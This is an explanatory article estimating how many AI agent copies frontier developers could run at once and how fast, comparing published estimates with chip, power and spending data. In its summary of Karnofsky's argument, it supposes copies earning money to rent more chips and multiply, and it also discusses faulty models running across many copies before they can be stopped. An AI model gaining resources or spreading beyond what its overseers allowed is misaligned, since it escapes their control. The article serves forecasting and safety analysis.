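# Estimates of how many AI agents could run in parallel, and how fast

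## What a copy, an agent and its speed are

Estimates of AI agent populations start from the computing power of one company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. They then calculate how many AI agents the company could run at the same time, and how fast each would work compared with a person. The computing power consists of specialised chips in data centres. These chips can both train a model and run it, so a company that has just finished training a model already has the chips to run many copies of it. The calculation is little more than a division, but people disagree a great deal about which quantities to divide. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power in AI, estimates around 100,000 human-equivalent workers for OpenAI using a method based on the human brain, while the 90% interval around its preferred figure extends to about 300 million.

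Much of the interest in these numbers comes from the prospect of AI doing AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce and the larger workforce builds better systems, which enlarge the workforce again. How strong this loop could be depends partly on how large the automated workforce is to begin with. Economists are also interested because labour limits economic growth, and Epoch AI points out that companies can double their stock of chips in a year, which is impossible for the human population.

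The number and speed of copies also matter for safety. All copies of a model share the same weights (the numbers that training produces), so a fault in the weights is present in every copy. How much the faulty model does depends on how many copies are running, how fast they work, and how long the correction window is (the time from the start of the fault until the model stops acting).

### Tokens, weights and copies

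Language models read and write text in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts the average at about three quarters of an English word. Models that reason before they answer also write tokens that the user never sees, and these count as output.

The model is a large collection of weights, around a trillion in some current models. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text and practice tasks through the model and adjusts the weights bit by bit to improve its outputs. After that the weights stay fixed. Inference means running the trained model. The chips read the weights from memory, combine them with the text so far, and produce one more token, then repeat the procedure with that token added.

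Inference leaves the weights unchanged, so one loaded model can serve many people at once. Each person gets a copy, meaning one running stream of the model working on its own task. Copies share the loaded weights, but each has its own key-value (KV) cache, a stored record of its context, which is everything the copy has read and written so far. The chips must read this record again for each new token.

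Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) analyses Kimi K2.6, an openly available model with about a trillion weights, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. The weights take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack reads them once per step for all the copies it is running. Each copy with 8,500 tokens of context adds less than 0.3 gigabytes to that reading, under a thousandth of what the weights require, so running a single copy would waste nearly all of the rack's capacity. The batch size is the number of copies that one loaded model serves together. In Epoch AI's idealised calculation, total output rises with batch size up to about 870 copies per rack. Past that point the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, and each additional copy only slows down the others.

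Batching can't make any single copy write faster, though, because each token depends on all the earlier tokens in its stream, so a copy has to write them one after another. The forum post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives an example in which one pass through the model takes 20 milliseconds, so a copy can write at most 50 tokens a second, but many other copies can share the same pass. The 20 milliseconds is a rough figure that varies with the model and the hardware. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, cites top speeds of about 400 tokens a second for the model Llama 3 8B and 150 for Llama 3 70B, which has almost nine times as many weights.

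Speed is the number of output tokens one copy produces per second, and throughput is the total number that all copies on a given set of chips produce per second. Some sources define throughput differently. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, which describes a benchmark for AI hardware, also counts input tokens, and this makes the figure many times larger for agents.

### Why agents use so many tokens

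An agent works through a task using tools such as a terminal or a browser, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a message. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". To fix a bug, for example, the model might first write a short request to open a file. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation. The model then receives the whole conversation again and writes its next request. This cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer.

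This means that the agent re-reads all the earlier rounds in every new one. *FlowPlan* (2026), a paper on reducing this overhead, notes that token use grows with both the number of calls to the model and the amount of context replayed at each call. In an invented example, an agent starts with 5,000 tokens of context, and each round adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, 300 written by the agent and 700 returned by a tool. After 50 rounds the agent has written 15,000 tokens and read about 1.5 million. After 100 rounds it has written twice as much, 30,000 tokens, but read nearly four times as much, almost 5.5 million.

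Real agents show the same pattern. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as coding agents on 500 real software repair tasks. On average, a task used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a one-shot question about code and 1,200 times as many as a chat about code, and most of the difference came from input tokens. Two runs on the same task could differ in token use by a factor of up to 30. Anthropic reports much smaller ratios from its own data, with agents using about 4 times as many tokens as chats and systems of several agents about 15 times as many. In both sources, the agents did different tasks from the chats they were compared with, so neither set of ratios should be applied to other kinds of work.

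Most of the re-reading takes little compute per token, because the KV cache saves the chips from processing old text from scratch, but there is a lot of it. When Bai and colleagues broke down the bill for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached input was the largest item at every stage of the work.

Agents have long contexts, which means more work per copy, so the same chips serve fewer agents than chat users. Epoch AI models general use as 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, and agent use as 25,000 or 128,000 tokens of input for the same output. The recorded coding sessions in the Artificial Analysis benchmark average about 27,000 tokens of input. In Epoch AI's example, the batch size beyond which extra copies add no throughput falls from about 870 to 130 when the input grows from 8,000 to 25,000 tokens.

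One agent, from the user's point of view, can also be several copies running on the chips. Anthropic's research product, for example, has a lead agent that starts three to five subagents in parallel, each with its own context, and waits for their results.

### The number of copies

Every estimate of this kind rests on one identity:

copies = (chips × tokens a second per chip) ÷ (tokens a second per copy)

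The part in the first brackets is the throughput. The identity follows from the definitions, so all the disagreement is over which values to put into it.

Analysts usually count chips in H100-equivalents, or H100e, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, converts all chips into this unit by their processing performance. That works well for training but less well for inference, because memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can read its memory) usually limits a model that is writing output. Dean uses memory bandwidth instead to count agents. No chip reaches its rated performance in practice, so the tokens a second per chip also depend directly on utilisation, the share of rated performance that becomes useful output.

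Economists write the same identity more compactly. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the number of copies as A × K ÷ c, where K is the computing power that a company devotes to inference, A is the quality of its algorithms, and c is the computing power needed to run one copy. Better algorithms therefore raise the number of copies without any new chips. However, c has no fixed value until somebody decides how fast a copy should run, and the formula does not show that choice.

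The speed a developer chooses affects how many copies it can run, as an example with made-up numbers shows. A developer has 10,000 chips, and each produces 1,000 tokens a second when every copy runs at 20 tokens a second. Together the chips produce 10 million tokens a second, enough for 500,000 copies. If the developer wanted copies that run at 100 tokens a second and the chips kept up their output, they could run 100,000. But output per chip would fall, because faster copies require smaller batches or spreading the model over more chips, and both can leave hardware idle. If output fell to 300 tokens a second per chip, the same chips would run only 30,000 copies.

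| Setting | Tokens a second per copy | Tokens a second per chip | Copies | Human-equivalent workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow copies | 20 | 1,000 | 500,000 | 864,000 |
| Fast copies, if output per chip held up | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 864,000 |
| Fast copies, with the loss of output | 100 | 300 | 30,000 | about 259,000 |

The identity counts only copies that are writing at a given moment, but agents also spend time waiting for tools. In the Artificial Analysis benchmark, a typical wait is about one second. An agent that writes 300 tokens a round at 100 tokens a second spends three seconds writing and one waiting, so it averages 75 tokens a second. Tripling its writing speed to 300 tokens a second would only double that average, to 150.

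### Copies, speed and human-equivalent output

The last column of the table also assumes that a person's eight-hour working day corresponds to 1 million output tokens. Chips run around the clock, so 10 million tokens a second come to 864 billion a day, which is the daily output of 864,000 human-equivalent workers. In every row, the number of workers differs from the number of copies. A copy that writes 20 tokens a second all day produces 1.7 million tokens and counts as 1.7 workers, while a copy at 100 tokens a second counts as 8.6. The first two rows therefore have the same number of workers, although their numbers of copies differ by a factor of five.

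Estimates of human-equivalent output and of AI speed relative to humans also depend heavily on the human baseline. A person typing 45 words a minute produces one token a second, so a copy running at 100 tokens a second is 100 times as fast. Epoch AI assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 8.4 tokens a second, which makes the same copy about 12 times as fast.

Published estimates don't all report the same quantity. Epoch AI estimates human-equivalent output, in "digital workers", by dividing the tokens a company can produce in a day by the tokens that represent a day of human work. It notes in a footnote that this calculation glosses over how fast the systems run. Dean gives copies and speed as separate figures, so comparing the two estimates without converting them would be a mistake. The human equivalence also holds only for tasks the AI can do, and Epoch AI says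 explicitly that its figure doesn't mean OpenAI could replace that many employees.

More copies cannot always make up for lower speed, because some work has to happen in order, so human-equivalent output alone is not enough to describe what a group of agents can do. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that research contains a chain of insights, each building on the one before, which more agents cannot shorten. If that chain makes up a tenth of the work, adding agents can speed up the whole by at most a factor of ten.

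The toy developer faces the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a task requires 10 million tokens written in sequence. A copy at 20 tokens a second needs almost six days to write them, and a copy at 100 tokens a second needs about 28 hours. If the model is faulty and the developer takes two days to stop it, the fast copies will have finished the task and the slow ones will be about a third of the way through, even though the slow setting produces more than three times as much output in total.

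## Estimating copies from the compute used in training

AI companies rarely publish how many chips they have or how well those chips perform, so outsiders find it hard to estimate the top half of the identity, chips times tokens per second per chip. The oldest shortcut starts from the training run instead, because the chips that trained a model can run it afterwards. Outsiders can often estimate how much computing the run took, and from that work out how much computing power the developer now has for copies.

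The unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition or multiplication. The numbers are large, so people write 3e25 for a 3 followed by 25 zeros. The compute used in a training run is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a set of chips in FLOP per second.

### Davidson's estimate for GPT-4

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, did this sum for OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, in a footnote to the Planned Obsolescence post *Continuous doesn't mean slow*. He took 3e25 FLOP as the training compute and assumed that training lasted four months, which is roughly 10 million seconds. (Exactly 10 million seconds would be a little under 116 days.) He put the cost of writing one token at 1e12 FLOP, and assumed that each copy writes 10 tokens a second. The rest is division:

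- 3e25 FLOP ÷ 10 million seconds = 3e18 FLOP a second
- 3e18 FLOP a second ÷ 1e12 FLOP a token = 3 million tokens a second
- 3 million tokens a second ÷ 10 tokens a second per copy = 300,000 copies

The figure of 10 tokens a second comes from Davidson's definition of an "expert-human level" AI, in which each token is worth as much as a tenth of a second of thought from a human expert. Ten tokens a second therefore match one expert, however fast people actually think. GPT-4 didn't meet that definition, so his 300,000 is the number of tasks GPT-4 could work on at once, and he doesn't claim that it equals 300,000 experts.

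The estimate changes in proportion to each input. Some estimates of GPT-4's training compute are closer to 2e25 FLOP, which gives 2e18 FLOP a second and 200,000 copies if the compute per token stays the same. A shorter training run raises the number of copies, because doing the same computation in half the time takes twice as many chips.

Davidson assumed that GPT-5 would have ten times as many weights and ten times as much training data as GPT-4, and that both would grow tenfold again for GPT-6. On these assumptions, OpenAI could run millions of copies of GPT-5 and tens of millions of GPT-6. If GPT-6 were as good at AI research as the average OpenAI researcher, the company's research workforce would grow from hundreds to tens of millions, a factor of about 100,000. He adds that instead of 10 million copies at human speed, OpenAI could run 1 million thinking ten times as fast or 100,000 thinking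 a hundred times as fast. This trade-off holds total output constant, although running copies faster usually reduces it.

### How copies grow with training compute

Why should ten times the weights and ten times the data give ten times the copies? Running a model on one token takes about 2 FLOP per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Training on one token takes about three times as much, because the chips first run the model forwards and then run a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight and costs about twice as much as the forward one. For a model with N weights and D tokens of training data, this gives:

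training compute = 6 × N × D

cost of one output token = 2 × N

Dividing the first by the second cancels N and leaves 3 × D. So the compute that trained a model could also pay for writing three times as many tokens as the model saw in training, whatever the model's size. For a training time of T seconds and a speed of s tokens a second per copy:

copies = 3 × D ÷ (T × s)

Davidson's inputs imply about 10 trillion tokens of training data. Tripling that to 30 trillion, then dividing by 10 million seconds and by 10 tokens a second, again gives 300,000 copies.

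He didn't know how much data OpenAI had used, so he relied on the Chinchilla rule. Hoffmann and colleagues at Google's DeepMind found in 2022 that, for a fixed amount of compute, a model performs best with about 20 tokens of training data for each weight, and they trained a model called Chinchilla that way. Substituting D = 20 × N into the first formula gives a training compute of 120 × N². At 3e25 FLOP, N is 500 billion weights and the compute per token is 1e12 FLOP.

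Under this rule, the size of the model, the amount of training data and the number of copies all grow with the square root of the training compute. A hundred times the compute gives ten times the copies, as in Davidson's step from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

Two other assumptions are possible. If compute per token stays flat, the number of copies grows in proportion to training compute. Compute per token would stay flat if a developer kept the model the same size and spent all the extra training compute on more data, or if better algorithms made up for a larger model. If compute per token instead rises in step with training compute, the number of copies doesn't grow at all. The formula gives this result when a developer runs out of new data and spends all the extra compute on a larger model. The table compares the assumptions, starting from Davidson's 300,000 copies and keeping his training time and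 speed per copy.

| Cost per token | Copies grow with | Copies at 100 times GPT-4's compute | Copies at 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in step with training compute | nothing | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Follows the Chinchilla rule | the square root of compute | 3 million | 30 million |
| Stays flat | compute | 30 million | 3 billion |

The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 doesn't fit any of the three neatly. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, calculated in *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023) that GPT-3's training compute was enough for 9e11 passes through the model, which implies about 300 billion tokens of training data. Davidson's figures imply 3e13 passes for GPT-4, about 33 times as many. GPT-4's training compute was about 100 times as large, so the square-root rule would predict a factor of only 10. The increase was larger because GPT-3 had fewer than two training tokens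 per weight, far below the Chinchilla ratio, so its successor could be scaled up mostly by adding data, a correction a developer can make only once. The comparison is also partly circular, because the GPT-4 figures come from the Chinchilla rule and OpenAI never published the real ones.

Steinhardt expected growth to slow after that, because the ratio is roughly proportional to the size of the dataset and the supply of natural text is limited. Images, other kinds of data and text written by models could make up some of the shortfall.

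### Other early estimates

The compute used to train a model is enough to run many copies of it for a short time or fewer copies for longer. Several authors therefore state their results in years of work. For GPT-3, Steinhardt divides the 9e11 passes by a human thinking speed of 380 words a minute and gets about 3,400 years. The developer could run 3,400 copies for a year at human speed, or the same number for 2.4 months at five times human speed.

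He forecasts that the compute used to train a typical large model of 2030 will be enough for the model to do 1.8 million years of work, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. Assuming that the training run lasts less than 1.2 years, he concludes that the developer could run 1.5 million copies at human speed. His median forecast is that the model will run at five times human speed, so 1.8 million agents could each do a year of work in 2.4 months. He thinks the developer could also run a fifth as many agents at 125 times human speed, and each would finish a year of work in about three days.

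Steinhardt checked the 1.5 million figure with a second method, based on usage instead of training compute. If a million people are using a model at the same moment, the company must have enough chips to run a million copies. ChatGPT had about 13 million daily users in January 2023, and he guessed that they received about 50,000 person-days of text a day. Twenty times that usage, which he considered fairly plausible for future systems, would be a million person-days of text a day.

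The largest of the early estimates appeared in 2022, a year before Steinhardt's. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote that whoever built the first human-level AI could use the computing power it took to build it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He took his inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates the compute needed for such a system by comparison with biology, including the human brain. He assumed the system would arrive around 2036 and wrote that a later date would only increase the number.

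Karnofsky argues that AI systems no more capable than people could still be dangerous because of their numbers. Several hundred million copies would equal 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, and over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. He adds that the number could grow, since the copies could earn money to rent more chips and could research ways to run more copies on each chip.

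In the same unit, Davidson's 30 trillion tokens come to about 95,000 years at 10 tokens a second.

| Estimate | Model | Years of work that the training compute could pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | GPT-3 | 3,400 |
| Davidson | GPT-4 | about 95,000 (converted) |
| Steinhardt | a large model of 2030 | 1.8 million |
| Karnofsky | the first human-level AI, around 2036 | several hundred million |

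The last two rows differ by a factor of more than 100, although the models are only about six years apart. Steinhardt knew that Cotra and Davidson got larger numbers, and guessed that this was mainly because of how he modelled the shortage of natural text. Karnofsky also considers a much more capable system, which can do more or less any intellectual task that a person can do remotely, and Cotra's method assumes that training a model takes vastly more compute than running it.

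In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the equivalent of tens of millions of Nvidia A100 chips by 2027. An A100 cost about $1 an hour and GPT-4 Turbo cost about $0.03 per 1,000 tokens, so he assumed that one chip could produce $1 worth of tokens, or about 33,000, in an hour. At that rate, 30 million chips would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. He assumed that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, and estimated roughly 200 million human equivalents (the division gives 167 million). Reserving half the chips for experiments leaves about 100 million.

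This estimate uses the price of tokens as the cost of running the model. It is too low if OpenAI made a profit on each token, because a chip could then generate more than 33,000 tokens an hour, and too high if OpenAI sold tokens at a loss.

Aschenbrenner's estimate also assumes that a much better model in 2027 would cost no more per token than GPT-4 Turbo. He gives two reasons. First, GPT-4 cost less to use in 2024 than GPT-3 did at its release, which suggests that efficiency gains had kept up with the growth of models. Second, he attributes about half of the growth in a model's "effective compute", measured in powers of ten, to more computing and half to better algorithms. Under the Chinchilla rule, the cost per token grows by half as many powers of ten as effective compute does. If the algorithmic gains also apply to running the model, they cancel out this increase. He admits that gains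 in training don't always carry over, and claims only that flat cost "doesn't seem crazy" as a rough approximation.

He also says the developer could run about 1 million copies at 100 times human speed. That figure looks too high on his own assumptions. He uses Steinhardt's rule for trading copies for speed, in which making each copy k² times as fast divides total output by k. Going from 5 to 100 times human speed makes each copy 20 times as fast, so k is about 4.5. Total output should then fall from 100 million human equivalents to about 22 million, which is enough for about 220,000 copies at 100 times human speed, while a million copies would need the full 100 million.

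Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, explained his estimate in less detail in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He wrote that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, which matched the size of the computing clusters he expected by about 2027, and that each instance would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He based the speed on existing models, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. Larger models are slower and newer chips are faster, and he thought these effects had roughly cancelled out so far.

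The range of 10 to 100 depends on which human activity he means. A 500-word page in 20 seconds is about 33 tokens a second. That is 33 times as fast as a person typing at one token a second, but only about four times as fast as a person thinking at 380 words a minute, the rate Steinhardt uses.

### How far apart the methods land

The methods give very different answers even for the same training run. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that by 2030 the industry could make enough chips to devote 100 million H100e to training, which would allow a run of 9e29 FLOP (range 1e29 to 5e30). The central figure is 30,000 times Davidson's figure for GPT-4. The table gives the number of copies that each method implies for such a run, assuming 10 million seconds of training and copies that write 10 tokens a second. These results are illustrative calculations, not forecasts by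 Epoch AI.

| Method | Copies |
|---|---|
| Fixed ratio of training cost to running cost, as for GPT-3 | 9,000 |
| Fixed ratio, as for GPT-4 | 300,000 |
| Chips: 256 tokens a second for GPT-4 on one H100, reduced for a larger model | 15 million |
| Chinchilla rule | 52 million |
| Human brain: 1e15 FLOP a second for each human equivalent | 90 million |
| Flat cost per token | 9 billion |

The fixed ratios are the hardest to justify. They assume that a developer with 30,000 times the compute would find no more training data than OpenAI had for GPT-4 or, for GPT-3's ratio, would use only the 300 billion tokens of 2020. The figure that holds compute per token constant assumes that algorithms or extra data can absorb the entire 30,000-fold increase.

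The other three methods give estimates within a factor of six of each other, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The chip method takes an estimate by the writer Benjamin Todd for GPT-4 on an H100 and divides it by 173, because the Chinchilla rule makes the new model 173 times as large, so it shares its main assumption with the row below it. The brain method doesn't depend on the size of a model, but it requires software as efficient as the brain, which nobody knows how to write.

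The mean of the six estimates, about 1.5 billion, is misleading because the flat-cost estimate is far larger than the other five, which are all below 100 million. Every estimate except the brain one also depends on the assumed human speed. Aschenbrenner's 100 tokens a minute is a sixth of Davidson's 10 tokens a second, so using Aschenbrenner's figure multiplies those five estimates by six.

These methods all assume that a token from the model is worth as much as a token of human thought. To drop the assumption, let q be the useful work in one of the model's tokens relative to one human token. A model that needs ten tokens where a person would need one has a q of 0.1. Then:

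human equivalents = tokens a second from all copies × q ÷ human tokens a second

The factor q has to multiply the output. It is easy to put it in the denominator by mistake, with the compute needed to run the model, and then a model that needs a thousand times as many tokens would seem to supply a thousand times as many workers. A q of 0.001 reduces the 52 million copies from the Chinchilla rule to 52,000 human equivalents, so q can matter as much as the choice between methods.

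### How the assumptions held up

Davidson assumed that GPT-5 would have ten times as many weights as GPT-4, or 5 trillion by his figures, and would use 1e13 FLOP per token. Epoch AI estimates that the GPT-5 OpenAI released in 2025 has only 50 to 300 billion active parameters, which are the weights used to produce any one token. Many recent models send each token through only some of their weights, so they can be large without needing much compute to run. At 2 FLOP per active parameter, GPT-5 would use 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which is 17 to 100 times less than Davidson assumed.

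That would allow 50 to 300 million copies on the cluster Davidson imagined for GPT-5, which had 100 times GPT-4's training compute. He expected about 3 million. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's training compute, so outsiders can't say whether such a cluster existed, but they can compare his figure with estimated use. Epoch AI's median estimate is that GPT-5 was producing 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025, which equals 22 million copies writing 10 tokens a second around the clock. If that is right, Davidson's 3 million was about seven times too low.

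Token prices have also fallen, whereas Aschenbrenner assumed they would stay flat. He used $30 per million tokens for GPT-4 Turbo, and Epoch AI uses $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5, a more capable model. Prices depend on competition and profit margins as well as costs, so this is only indirect evidence about how many tokens a chip can generate.

The assumptions about tokens per task erred in the opposite direction, because they were too low. GPT-5 reasons at length before it answers, and Epoch AI reports that it typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. The tasks come from METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Davidson's assumption of 10 tokens a second comes to 36,000 tokens for an hour of human work, and GPT-5 used 3 to 28 times as many. Aschenbrenner's baseline comes to 6,000 tokens, and GPT-5 used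 17 to 167 times as many.

Aschenbrenner considered that future models would use more tokens, but he thought his calculation already covered this by counting a human equivalent as 100 tokens a minute. That would be true only if a model needed no more tokens than a person's inner monologue. Tripling his 100 million to reflect the lower price, then dividing by 17 to 167, gives 2 to 18 million human equivalents. This correction applies to software tasks of this kind. Epoch AI notes that in translation, for example, GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest, so the correction there would raise his number.

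All the estimates that divide one FLOP figure by another also leave out the limit that memory bandwidth sets when a model generates text. Davidson's 3e18 FLOP a second is the rate the chips achieved in training, where they can process long stretches of text at once. Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of 5 to 30% for inference, so a cluster would probably run copies at a lower rate than it achieved in training.

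The number of chips used in training may also differ from the number available to run copies. Steinhardt treated the training chips as a lower bound, because a developer can buy or rent more, and he thought an organisation with strong reasons could increase its copies by another factor of ten. Aschenbrenner expected the chips that serve users to far outnumber those in training clusters. But a developer training its next model can't use all of its training chips to run copies of the last one. By 2025 Epoch AI could estimate OpenAI's inference chips directly, using figures reported by the news site The Information.

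## How much compute a developer can give to agents

A developer's electricity supply is a more direct guide to how many chips it has than its last training run, because each chip needs a known amount of power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five developers, based mostly on power figures, company accounts and analysts' reports.

| Developer | H100e in December 2025 (median) | 90% interval |
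|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

The chip counts cover research, training and inference together. They include rented chips, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

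### From electric power to chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its capacity over time: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The number of H100e this power supports depends on the age of the chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), an H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, so 1.9 gigawatts could run 1.3 million of them. The newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but is rated at 2.53 times the computing speed, so the same power would support 2.3 million H100e if all of OpenAI's chips were GB200s. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia had sold a few months earlier, and estimates a total of 1.74 million H100e.

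The largest uncertainty is what the 1.9 gigawatts includes. Epoch AI gives a 10% chance that it covers cooling and other overheads as well as the computers, in which case OpenAI had just over 1 million H100e. Epoch AI also used a separate method, dividing OpenAI's reported cloud spending by the rental price of chips, which gives 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 and the power method gives 384,000.

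The evidence for Anthropic's figure is weaker, because the 1.4 gigawatts used to calculate it comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. About half of Anthropic's power probably goes to Trainium2, an Amazon chip that does roughly a quarter less computing per watt than the rest of its fleet. Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, while its power capacity was about 75% of OpenAI's. Scaling OpenAI's 1.74 million by the spending ratio would give about 730,000, which is below Epoch AI's interval. But Amazon's and Google's chips may be cheaper to rent, and Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year. One campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana already held about 470,000 H100e.

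Anthropic also rents Nvidia chips and Google's own chips, called TPUs, so a total of around a million is more plausible than 730,000.

Outsiders know roughly how many chips Google and Meta own but not how many each company's AI lab gets. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e and had 3.4 million of them running. Google's finance chief said that about half of its AI compute serves cloud customers, and some of that half runs DeepMind's Gemini models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind gets 46% of the total, with a range of 32% to 67%, and calls parts of that estimate guesswork. At Meta, the lab shares chips with the systems that choose posts and advertisements, and Epoch AI estimates that the lab gets about half.

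### Newer figures

The December 2025 estimates were well out of date by late 2026. A data insight listed in Epoch AI's *Publications* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's spending has been growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold.

Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing support the figure. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports that compute expenses for the first nine months of 2026 rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion. Subtracting the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent in the first half leaves about $9.8 billion for the third quarter.

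Dividing spending by a rental price gives an estimate of the number of chips. At $1.20 to $2 an hour per H100e, roughly the range Epoch AI uses for large contracts in 2024 and 2025, $40 billion a year pays for 2.3 to 3.8 million H100e running continuously. That is two to three times the December estimate. The true number could be lower, because chip rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026 and the $40 billion may include more than chips.

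OpenAI's president said the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and some analysts expect it to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute could quadruple again in 2026, which would give OpenAI about 7 million H100 equivalents.

### How a developer divides its chips

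Developers use chips to run experiments, train new models and run finished ones. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research and development (R&D) in 2025. In 2024, most of its R&D compute went to experiments, and final training runs took much less.

Anthropic spends a larger share on research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) worked out this division from the company's filing:

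| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (52%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

Anthropic's own agents fall under the third row, and the filing doesn't separate them from training. It describes compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so managers can move chips between these uses. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 from the $2.38 billion of compute that served customers, or almost $7 for each dollar of compute. It says demand exceeds the compute it has, so the chips that run internal agents could have earned money by serving customers instead.

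The share of its compute that a developer could give to agents ranges widely. Dean's supplement to AI 2027 gives research agents 6% of the leading developer's compute, which would be about 105,000 of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e. Giving agents all of the half used for inference would raise that to about 870,000, and giving them every chip would raise it to 17 times the 6% share.

Internal use appears to be rising quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. This growth can't last long. If internal agents started with 1% of the chips and their share of compute grew fast enough to double the chips they used each month, while the total number of chips doubled in six months, they would be using about a third of all the chips by the end of that period.

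The share to use depends on the question. Someone estimating how much AI could speed up AI research should count the developer's own agents. Someone estimating the damage from a faulty model should also count customers' agents, because they run on the same weights. Some customers' agents run on chips outside the developer's own fleet. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models could have added up to 25% to OpenAI's total. OpenAI may not control those chips, in which case it couldn't reassign them to research.

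### Chips in a crisis

A developer could give agents a larger share of its compute in an emergency, for instance to search for security holes before an attacker finds them. If OpenAI stopped all research and training, it could double the compute available for inference. Buying more chips would take much longer, since Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead.

If the emergency is a fault in the model itself, however, the developer may need to retrain it on the same chips that run the agents. Suppose retraining takes 2 million H100e-days (an invented figure). That would occupy 100,000 H100e for 20 days, or 500,000 for four days if the work divides perfectly across more chips. A developer with 1.74 million H100e that chose the four-day schedule would have at most 1.24 million left for agents. A worst-case estimate therefore counts some chips twice if it gives every chip to the faulty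 agents and also assumes a fast retraining run.

A developer that takes the faulty model offline can use the chips that were running it for the repair. Competition for chips is greatest when the developer keeps the model running for customers while it works on a replacement.

### One developer or the whole world

Companies had bought about 20 million H100e of AI chips by the end of 2025. Chips take time to install, so Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the running total, and the five developers in the first table together probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller AI companies, openly available models, recommendation systems and other uses.

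The forum post *Counting AGIs* counts only the chips of a single developer. In the comments, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that a capable system would soon run on most of the world's compute. Counting the world's chips instead of one developer's would multiply the number of agents by about nine.

His objection deserves to be taken seriously, because if one system did far more valuable work than anything else on those chips, its developer could outbid the other users. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e, equal to a quarter of Anthropic's compute in December 2025. Money alone would not be an obstacle either, since renting the other 14 million running H100e for three weeks at $1.50 an hour each would cost about $11 billion, less than Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

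That price is unrealistic, though, because other users have contracts for most of those chips and would want far more to give them up. The disagreement is about how soon a developer could get the chips. Even fast ordinary growth takes years to concentrate them. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total each year, reaching about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. Byrnes's view holds only if chips change hands much faster than that.

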